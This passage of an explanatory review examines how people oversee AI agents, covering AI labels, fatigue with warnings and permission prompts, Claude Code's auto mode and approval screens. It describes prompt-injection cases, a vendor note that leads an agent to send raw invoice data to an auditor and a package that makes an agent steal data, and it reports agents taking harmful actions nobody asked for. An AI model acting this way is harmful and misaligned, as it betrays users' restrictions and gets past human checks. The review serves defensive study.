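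Without labels, people already preferred the expert style to the AI style on eight of the ten scales, with differences of up to *d* = 0.60. Correct labels raised ratings of how well the advice fitted the situation (*d* = 0.40) but did not detectably change the differences between the three styles. When AI-style advice carried one of the other two labels, people rated both its fit and its overall quality higher (*d* = 0.42 for both). Expert-style advice also lost part of its lead on fit.

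Kapadia and colleagues suggest that an AI label may nevertheless make people more careful, because some differences between the styles were clearest when the advice carried that label. This analysis was exploratory, and it doesn't show that people got better at telling good advice from bad. Every version had the same substance, so people who rated one as more misleading than another were reacting to how it sounded. Closer attention to tone wouldn't help the customer spot a wrong price in a polite, well-written email. The participants also reported what they would do rather than making real financial decisions.

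The finding on wrong labels matters more for agents because they often write in someone else's name. If the €12,400 email goes out with the manager's signature, the customer sees the agent's text under a human label. A customer who assumes the manager knows the price list has less reason to question the figure.

People also form their own beliefs about where something came from, regardless of the label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Some photographs had a credit, and some AI images had a label. Participants remembered the image's origin poorly, and many believed the real photograph was synthetic. Labels did little to correct these mistaken beliefs. Believing an image came from an AI lowered demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality by about 10 percentage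 points, even when the photograph was real.

### When labels raised belief in false posts

The least encouraging result comes from an experiment in China from March to May 2024. Its 433 participants each rated the credibility of eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all the posts, half of them accurate and half based on rumours that experts had debunked. A survey platform randomly selected some posts to carry a red notice at the top, "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

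The notice lowered the credibility ratings of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised those of false posts, so the gap between them narrowed by more than 0.21 points. Both changes are in the wrong direction, but the ratings don't directly measure how well people tell accurate posts from false ones when deciding what to accept.

The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more believable, but also as cold, which makes good explanations less convincing. They add that favourable attitudes to AI in China may strengthen the first reaction. Among participants with more negative views of AI, the notice lowered ratings of accurate posts more than it did among others and, on food safety, raised ratings of false posts less.

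The way the researchers chose the posts allows a simpler explanation. They kept only accurate posts that had scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false posts that had scored between 1.5 and 2.5. If the notice just made people less sure of their judgement, their ratings would move towards the middle of the scale. Accurate posts would then lose credibility and false ones would gain it, even if nobody thought of AI as objective. The experiment didn't test this explanation. If it is right, labels would still be a problem, because people who are less sure of a correct judgement are easier to mislead.

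The result may also depend on the label's wording and the topics. "Was detected" could suggest that an automated system had examined the post, and readers might assume it had looked at the content too. Each topic had only four posts, and none showed the author names, likes or comments that readers would normally use to judge a source.

Most studies elsewhere have found different results. Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels made both true and false headlines seem less accurate. Li and Yang found no significant overall effect of labels on health content. According to a Social Science Research Council news item (2026), the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, conducted a meta-analysis on misinformation made with generative AI, covering 60 effects from 24 publications and 33,801 participants. On average, labels made this misinformation seem modestly less credible,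 but the effects varied widely with medium, design and context. Giving people correct information in advance worked more consistently. The Chinese experiment is therefore evidence that labels can backfire, but weaker evidence that they usually do.

### Wording about origin and wording about harm

If the label "AI-generated" gives people too little information about accuracy, a different wording might give them more. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels about how an image was made with labels about its potential to mislead. Its two experiments, run in late 2023, included 7,579 Americans in total. Each participant saw one post with a misleading AI image, did an unrelated task and then rated how much they believed the post's claims.

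Every label lowered belief. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, a label saying both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The reported figures imply that each message alone lowered it by slightly more than 0.2, so the combined label had a larger effect than either message alone, but a smaller effect than the sum of the two.

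The plain AI label had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In the first experiment, the other three labels reduced sharing and liking. As with the chatbot banners described earlier, a label can affect one kind of response while barely changing another.

Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images, so they could measure how labels changed belief in false claims but not in true ones. A wording that lowers belief in false claims by 0.34 might lower belief in true ones just as much. In the formula, stronger wording increases *k*, but discrimination improves only if *w* is larger than *r*. A warning about harm can meet that condition if someone first identifies the misleading items and puts the warning only on those, but its advantage then comes from that person's judgement as well as from the wording.

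An agent has no such person behind it. If it could detect that €12,400 was the wrong price, it could correct the draft instead of labelling it. A "may be misleading" label on every email the agent wrote would have the same weakness as the "AI can make mistakes" line in chatbots.

### More detail about what the AI did

Altay and Gilardi attributed their result to readers assuming that "AI-generated" meant an AI had done everything without supervision. A more detailed label could correct that impression and might also give readers a reason to check. Prajod, Cools and colleagues tested this in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), using news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Some readers saw a one-line disclosure, while others saw a paragraph that described the AI's tasks, mentioned review by a human editor and gave an address for reporting errors.

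After each article, readers could use a token to see its source. They believed tokens were limited, so using one seemed to leave fewer for later articles. At the end of each session, they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
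| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Readers checked more sources when they saw a disclosure, but only the detailed version lowered trust, and only for lifestyle articles. Subscriptions fell overall, though the drop was just short of statistical significance. A one-line disclosure therefore seems to increase checking without a general loss of trust, which is what supporters of labels want.

The evidence for this is thin, though. Prajod and colleagues recruited 40 people and analysed 34, after excluding six who had missed or not read the disclosure in at least one session. People who miss a notice in real use still make decisions, so excluding them makes disclosures look more effective than they would be. Everyone also read the articles without disclosures first, so some of the later increase in checking may have come from practice with the tokens or from a wish to use them up. Eight participants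 said they had used a token because they had reached the last article.

Participants also often checked for reasons other than accuracy. In interviews, 22 mentioned interest in the topic as a reason for using a token, and 19 mentioned trust. A token revealed only the original article's headline and its publisher's logo, which would seldom expose a factual error. The experiment included no planted errors, so it can't show whether people who checked more made better decisions.

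Participants still liked having the detail. Of the 34, 22 preferred the long disclosure and 11 preferred the short one. Most of those 11 wanted a short notice that they could open for more. Some participants compared the long version to cookie notices, which people accept without reading.

The clearest improvement in telling true content from false came from an indicator that showed more than the content's origin. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) compared a plain AI label with an indicator of "provenance density", which showed readers a verified attribute of the information. Readers who saw the indicator distinguished true from fabricated content better than those who saw the plain label or nothing, and their ratings of the two kinds of content differed by *d* = 1.82. Readers took the plain label as a sign of risk. The indicator can also mislead, because some misconceptions score highly on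 it and a reader who trusts the score will believe them.

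## Do people keep reading confirmation prompts?

A confirmation step can stop the email with €12,400 in it only if the manager reads the draft before pressing "approve". The manager may well read the first prompt of the day, but critics of frequent prompts expect the fiftieth to get a glance at most, because attention fades with repetition (habituation).

Researchers studied habituation to software warnings long before AI agents existed. Their participants were protecting their own computers and phones, but like people supervising an agent, they were interrupted by a box and had to decide whether to continue. Newer studies look at people who supervise coding agents, and most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent.

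### How attention fades

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed variations of one consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite requests and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to agree. Böhme and Köpsell suspect that licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one.

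The habit of ignoring harmless messages can carry over to a serious one. *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) found in an online experiment that people who had got used to a frequent notification unrelated to security paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to follow it. The effect depended on how alike the two messages looked, and tiredness didn't explain it. A programmer who has approved a hundred requests to run tests may therefore overlook the first request to delete a database if it appears in the same kind of box.

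Brain imaging suggests that people's response to a warning starts to weaken almost at once. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. The usual explanation is that the brain forms a model of a new sight and responds less when later sights match it. People don't decide to do this, and Anderson, Vance and colleagues concluded from an earlier imaging study that this habituation isn't a sign of laziness or carelessness.

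Someone who recognises a familiar warning at a glance may still respond to it correctly, so lower brain activity doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. Researchers also had to measure what people did.

### Three weeks of app permissions

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 102 students who used their own Android phones. Each weekday for three weeks, the students picked three apps from a list of ten, installed them and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Most of the possible permissions were harmless, such as setting an alarm, but four were risky, including charging purchases to the student's credit card and recording audio at any time. The researchers told the students not to install apps that requested any of those four. The students had to pass a quiz on the four before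 starting, so they knew which permissions were risky and only had to notice them.

One group of students always saw the same warning design, while the other saw a design that changed each time, sometimes with an animation. Both groups at first refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the group with the fixed design refused 55% and the group with the changing design refused 76%.

In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each further warning lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. Over the 71 or so warnings that the average student saw, the odds with the fixed design fall from 8 to 1 in favour of refusing to roughly 6 to 5. Students were more likely to refuse a risky app after a day or more without warnings. In a separate five-day experiment with brain imaging and eye tracking, attention also recovered partly overnight,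 but not enough to offset the overall decline.

Habituation may not be the only cause. Nothing bad happened to students who installed risky apps, so they may have learned that ignoring the warnings was safe. That could explain why both groups heeded the warnings less over time, but not why the group with the fixed design got worse faster. Varying the appearance of an agent's confirmation prompts can slow habituation, but users will still learn from experience that the actions they approve almost always turn out to be fine.

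The changing design may also have made students warier of apps in general. Vance and colleagues measured refusals only for risky apps, so their result doesn't show whether students also turned down more safe apps.

### Warnings that most people heeded

By 2013, many security specialists believed that users ignored warnings regardless of their content. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested this belief on more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to people during normal browsing. A malware warning means that a site may infect the computer, and a phishing warning means that it may trick people into giving away passwords. A certificate warning means that the browser can't confirm a site's identity, so somebody could be intercepting the connection. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked past.

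| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded five of the six kinds of warning most of the time, and they tended to heed the more accurate kinds. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right. Certificate warnings were often false alarms, so clicking past one can be sensible. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a certificate warning because of a configuration mistake.

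Some of the data look like fatigue. In Chrome, people clicked past the most common type of certificate error more often (82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates) and more quickly than any other type. Technical skill didn't reliably make people more cautious. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked past 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users clicked past 9%. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, so skill alone can't explain the difference, but these results give little reason to assume that programmers will read an agent's prompts more carefully than other people do.

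Design made a large difference to whether people heeded Chrome's certificate warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) rewrote the warning in plain language, made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the option to proceed behind a link marked "Advanced". After Google released the new version, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%. But in surveys, people understood the new warning little better than the old ones. They were following a visual cue, and they probably turned back more often from harmless sites as well as dangerous ones.

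That trade can be worth making in a browser, where turning back usually means missing one page. It would work badly for an agent that asks before most of its actions, because the user wants nearly all of them. A malware warning is informative because it appears only when something seems wrong. A permission prompt that appears before every command gives no such signal, so the user has to read the commands to find the dangerous one.

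### One dangerous command among routine ones

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested ways to draw attention to the part of a dialog that matters for the decision. According to Vance and colleagues, participants saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its contents changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed by a factor of three.

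Anthropic obtained almost the same figure in August 2026 with people supervising a coding agent. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated review, judged the same commands.

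The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
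| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a tester check whatever auto mode allowed would have stopped only 6 more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught and 5% of those it missed. They added little because the commands that auto mode missed were also hard for people to spot.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop fits habituation, and it came faster than among the students with their phones, who saw about five warnings a day. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click without reading may also get through 50 prompts sooner. Unless the dangerous command's timing was random, some of the drop could reflect who was still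 being tested by then.

Even testers who had seen few prompts approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If all the testers had stayed that alert, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and nearly 900 would still have gone through. Most of the failure therefore came from something other than fading attention within the session, and resetting the testers' attention every hour would not have fixed it. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, failed to recognise the commands as dangerous, or not cared what happened in a test environment.

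### From testers to people with their own projects

Participants may well have been indifferent because they were in a test environment, a problem that also affected earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt describe one by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues in which more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click past a warning, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. In another, by Schechter and colleagues, 57 people met a certificate warning while logging in to a bank. Overall, 53% clicked past it, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

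Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose. People with a real project at stake would probably refuse more often. But even if they stopped three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop about 41%, less than half of auto mode's 89%.

The setting also removed the main advantage of asking the user, because a tester given someone else's task doesn't know privately what that person meant. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the study tested whether people notice an obvious hazard, not whether they can spot an action that is harmful only given what they wanted. Auto mode is also worse at catching the second kind. It missed 17% of real overreaching actions in the March test described earlier, and *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent evaluation, found a higher miss rate on tasks designed to leave the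 limits of the user's permission unclear.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. In its announcement, it promotes auto mode partly by reporting that customers' programmers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. The company also paid for the study and decided what to publish from it, though that doesn't make the counts wrong.

The study doesn't report how many safe commands each side would have blocked, so nobody can calculate discrimination, the difference between the approval rates for safe and dangerous commands, for either side. But testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so their discrimination can't have exceeded 13.6 points even if they approved every safe one. Auto mode would have had to block about three-quarters of safe commands to score that low. Anthropic reports that it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in the March test, and that at the payroll company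 Gusto only about one session in ten includes any block. The missing number is therefore unlikely to reverse the comparison.

Willison, who writes independently about AI tools, accepted the main conclusion the day after the announcement was published, calling confirmation fatigue real. But he noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a program that secretly steals data to download some files before running the package's tests. The command would look routine, so a person who read the prompt carefully would probably approve it too. Willison recommends keeping agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which doesn't depend on anyone spotting the bad command. Anthropic concedes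 in its announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

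Unlike the testers, these users had real projects, and the result supports the experiment. But it couldn't replace the experiment, because the users chose their own mode. People who work on live systems may prefer to approve actions by hand, and their sessions would contain more serious accidents in either mode. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If auto mode led to more flags for trivial reasons, its share of serious cases would fall without any improvement in safety.

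### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic treats the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users click by reflex. But users who read every prompt carefully would also approve most of them if few were dangerous, and nobody knows how many were.

If users approve 970 of 1,000 prompts, they refuse 30. The table shows how many dangerous commands those 30 refusals could have stopped, under three assumptions about how many of the 1,000 prompts were for dangerous commands. In the best case, users refuse dangerous commands before any others, and in the other case they refuse 30 prompts at random.

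| Dangerous commands (assumed) | Stopped in the best case | Stopped by random refusals, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (100%) | 0.03 (3%) |
| 10 | 10 (100%) | 0.3 (3%) |
| 50 | 30 (60%) | 1.5 (3%) |

Suppose two reviewers each approve 97% of 1,000 commands, 10 of which are dangerous. The best possible reviewer refuses all 10 and approves 98% of the safe ones, so discrimination, the approval rate for safe commands minus the rate for dangerous ones, is 98 points. A reviewer who approves at random has a discrimination of zero. A 97% approval rate means 30 refusals, so it proves that dangerous commands got through only if more than 30 were dangerous. If just one was, a reviewer who refused only that command would approve 99.9%, and a reviewer with a 97% rate would have refused at least 29 safe commands.

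If real users stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, as participants in the experiment did, they would refuse one or two of the 10, and 28 or 29 of their 30 refusals would be of safe commands. People would then be refusing mostly because they wanted the work done differently, not because of danger.

Repeated prompts also inflate the approval rate. A programmer who approves the same harmless test command nine times and refuses one deletion has an approval rate of 90%. If the agent remembered the first approval and stopped asking about the test, the rate would be 50%. Akhawe and Felt made the same point about certificate warnings in browsers, because Firefox remembered which warnings a person had dismissed and Chrome asked every time.

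By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off some prompts, either by using the mode that skips permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for typed commands. Many have exempted whole programming languages, which lets almost any command run without a prompt, so the 97% approval rate leaves out dangerous commands as well as safe ones. The rate would be more worrying if users had exempted only safe commands, because the remaining prompts would then be riskier.

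The approval rate has also risen, and Anthropic put it at 93% in March 2026. If the two figures are comparable, users now refuse less than half as often as before. They may be reading the prompts less, or the agent may be proposing fewer actions that they would want to refuse.

### Why people refuse plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which Anthropic takes as evidence that users examine plans more closely.

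That may be right. Plans appear less often than permission prompts, so users have had less chance to get used to them. Plans also arrive before the work begins, when users are still thinking about the task. The gap shows that users haven't simply fallen into the habit of agreeing with the agent.

But a plan gives people more to disagree with. Suppose it contains 16 separate choices and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each. The chance of accepting all 16 is 0.97^16, or about 61%, so the user would reject about 39% of plans even if they gave each choice as much attention as a single command. Real choices aren't independent, and nobody has counted them, but the gap in rejection rates between plans and single commands could arise without any difference in attention.

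Rejecting a plan also serves a different purpose from rejecting a command. Users can reject a plan as a normal way to ask for changes, while rejecting a command interrupts work they have already started. If the command carries out an approved plan, they have also already agreed to it in outline. Another possible explanation is that people who ask for plans are the ones who most like reviewing things. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could put the same error in a plan for some users and in a command for others, then count how many in each group notice it.

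### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users rely less on approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking each step beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

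The rise in interruptions is evidence against the bleakest view of habituation, that experienced users simply stop caring, but it doesn't establish that they were watching closely. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings at the time also required beginners to approve each action, so some of the shift may just be people changing a setting they disliked. And people who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session, leaving a group that trusted it from the start.

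Users' reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself categorized, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users already had enough help to continue alone. If the same mix holds for experienced users, they step in with context or a correction in about 3 turns out of 100. As with refusals, nobody can tell whether that is a lot without knowing how many turns contained a mistake.

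People may intervene less because the agent has improved, so a falling number of interventions doesn't by itself mean that they are neglecting their job. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

These figures describe people who started out with manual approval. Auto mode is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so many new users may never start by approving each command. It is unclear from the February data whether they would be worse at knowing when to interrupt, because they haven't learned what the agent does by reading its requests, or better, because they haven't spent weeks learning to click "yes".

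Interrupting works best where mistakes are easy to see and reverse. Anthropic points out that programmers can test an agent's code and compare versions before releasing it, and that supervision may develop differently in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. In its sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible; its example is sending an email to a customer. A manager who watches the agent and interrupts when something looks wrong can stop the next email but can't take back the one quoting €12,400.

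## What does the person approving need to see?

A manager who reads every confirmation prompt carefully can still approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent reconciling supplier invoices. Its user wants an outside auditor to receive "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note that contains a prompt injection and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

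The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. The problem arose several steps earlier, when the agent put the raw rows into the file, so rereading the prompt wouldn't reveal it. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because people can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

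Common advice to approvers leaves out the question of where a file's contents came from. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* lists five questions to ask before approving a command, including which files it touches and whether it is reversible, but not this one.

Checking the finished work may not help either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a coding agent can delete data or expose a secret without leaving any trace in the code it writes. They surveyed 203 developers who use these agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to be representative, but they suggest that developers who review code carefully don't always check an agent's actions as carefully before approving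 them.

### Four screens for the same requests

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen would help. They gave 80 volunteers the job of approving or denying an agent's requests, with 20 people using each of four screens:

- The conventional screen had a short description of the action.
- The second screen added the exact arguments, meaning the values the agent would pass to the tool, such as the recipient and the attachment.
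- The third added the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's steps in time order.
- The fourth had the same facts as the third, but it linked the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence.

Each person judged 12 requests, six that were safe and six that broke the user's restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of 12-step workflows.

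| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Discrimination | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 36.7 points | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 46.7 points | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55.0 points | 38.6 s |
| Linked consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 61.6 points | 33.2 s |

With the linked screen, approvals of unsafe requests fell by about 31 points compared with the conventional screen. Approvals of safe requests also fell, by about 6 points, so people became slightly warier overall. But extra caution doesn't explain the whole improvement, because sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones, rose from 1.26 to 1.77.

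Most of the drop in unsafe approvals, from 55.0% to 24.2%, came from adding information, with a fall of 22.5 points between the first screen and the third. Linking the same facts was associated with a further drop of 8.3 points, or 7.9 after adjusting for differences between people and scenarios. The 95% interval for this last step runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the linked statement may make no difference to unsafe approvals. Hossain and colleagues give no interval for the whole drop, but it is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, even with 20 people per screen.

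The linked screen was about five seconds faster than the log, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero. Both were much more demanding than the conventional prompt. On a workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, people rated the log 44, the linked screen 43 and the conventional prompt 27.

The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities, and the data they were protecting belonged to an imaginary user. Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister their analyses, and they don't report assigning people to the screens at random. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave people a good reason to look for problems. Unsafe requests would be far rarer at work.

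Suppose that one request in 1,000 is unsafe and that the rates in the table still hold. Over 1,000 requests, replacing the conventional screen with the linked one would add nearly five hours of review time and about 58 refusals of safe requests. On average, it would stop 0.3 more unsafe requests. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers, but clearly not for test runs. The rates probably wouldn't hold, though, because people pay less attention to prompts they see repeatedly.

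### What the fullest screen contains

Hossain and colleagues call their linked screen the Cumulative Consent Ledger, and they designed it around four principles.

1. **Restate what the user asked for.** The restriction appears at the top in the user's own words, so the approver doesn't have to remember it.
2. **Show the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from software that records the agent's calls, not from the agent's description of them. If any of these change after the review, the software checks again.
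3. **State the combined consequence.** Just above the buttons, the screen explains that the attachment contains material derived from raw invoice rows and that approving would transfer it to the auditor.
4. **Keep every claim checkable.** The approver can open the steps behind the statement, and any gap in the evidence appears as a gap.

The statement describes what will happen without calling it a violation, so the approver still has to judge whether it breaks the restriction. This made the experiment fairer, because naming the violation would have given the fourth screen a fact that the third lacked.

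The first principle would help the manager if the agent tried to send an email it had only been asked to draft, because the words "draft a reply" would appear above a request to send one. The principle would do little to expose the wrong price, which breaks no stated restriction. A history of the agent's steps would show that it had opened the price list before writing the email, which might reassure the manager. To catch the swapped digits, the manager would need to see the price in the email beside the price in the list.

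Even within the task it was built for, the linked screen did no better than the log when a violation hinged on a dependency across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. The numbers are small, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that the one-sentence linked statement is too short to explain how data passed through several files. They suggest a diagram or a step-by-step account for those cases.

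### Where the evidence comes from

The volunteers saw accurate statements. In a real product, software would have to work out the consequence itself and couldn't safely rely on the agent's account. Research that Hossain and colleagues cite found that people rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them.

Their system therefore keeps its own record of what the agent does. Whenever the agent creates a file, the system lists everything the agent used to make it as a source. The raw invoice rows stay listed as a source of report.csv even if the agent renames the file or changes its format. This can overstate the connection, because the agent may not have copied every input, but it keeps sensitive sources on record. Before an action with outside consequences, the system compares the action's likely effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation"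 or "unknown".

In a test on 120 violating actions and 120 harmless ones, the system flagged 107 of the violations, missed 7 and marked 6 as unknown. It wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless actions and marked 2 as unknown. Knowing where a file came from made a large difference. The full system flagged 69 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 48 when the researchers removed the links between files and 51 when parts of the record were missing.

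If the system misses a violation, the approver's screen shows no warning for it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong but confident summary could cause the automation bias that the screen is meant to prevent. They propose a further experiment to test whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries.

A person may not be needed to enforce restrictions this explicit. By their figures, software that blocked everything it marked as a violation or unknown would let through 7 of the 120 violating actions and 113 of the 120 harmless ones, a discrimination of about 88 points. People using the best screen scored about 62. The two tests used different cases, so the comparison is rough. Hossain and colleagues would let the software block the actions it marks as violations and send the unknown cases to a person, with the missing evidence spelled out.

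### The cost of checking

More evidence takes longer to read, so it can help only if people think it is worth reading. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. If checking the explanation takes as much work as the task, people may as well accept the AI's answer.

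Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who were solving mazes rather than supervising agents. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, which was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. A written route ("left, up, right") contained the same information but was no better than no explanation, presumably because following it was tedious. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong exits. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when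 they earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent.

Like the written route, the chronological log contains all the facts, but the reader has to piece them together. The linked statement is closer to the highlighted route, which would explain why it was quicker to use. But the difference in unsafe approvals is uncertain, so the comparison with mazes isn't yet well supported.

Mazes are also unusually easy to check, because anyone can see whether a route crosses a wall. Even so, *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that a route that crosses a wall shows the AI's explanation is wrong but doesn't prove that no route to that exit exists. In many practical decisions, an explanation that lists the factors behind a recommendation rarely lets people confirm that it is right.

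An explanation that people can't check may only make them more likely to approve. *SCOPE* (2026), a study of permission requests in phone apps, cites earlier research in which users were 12% more likely to grant a permission when given a reason for it. That figure doesn't separate good requests from bad ones. "Sending the price the customer asked for" would give the manager nothing to check. "Email: €12,400. Price list: €14,200" would take two seconds to read and would expose the mistake.

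### Faster checking and false confidence

Many agents display a trace, a running account of their steps and reasons, but people often don't read it. Several practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped or gave up on the agent's displayed reasoning because it took too much time or had too much information.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make traces more useful. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

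The first study examined the existing trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

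For the second study, the researchers designed three kinds of summary. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants correctly judged only 39% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of the three. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they correctly judged 65%, though the summaries were tested on different tasks. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake in one of the steps, such as copying the wrong price from the right price list.

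The display in the third study put the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace, with links to the supporting screenshots and web pages. A green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four finished answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

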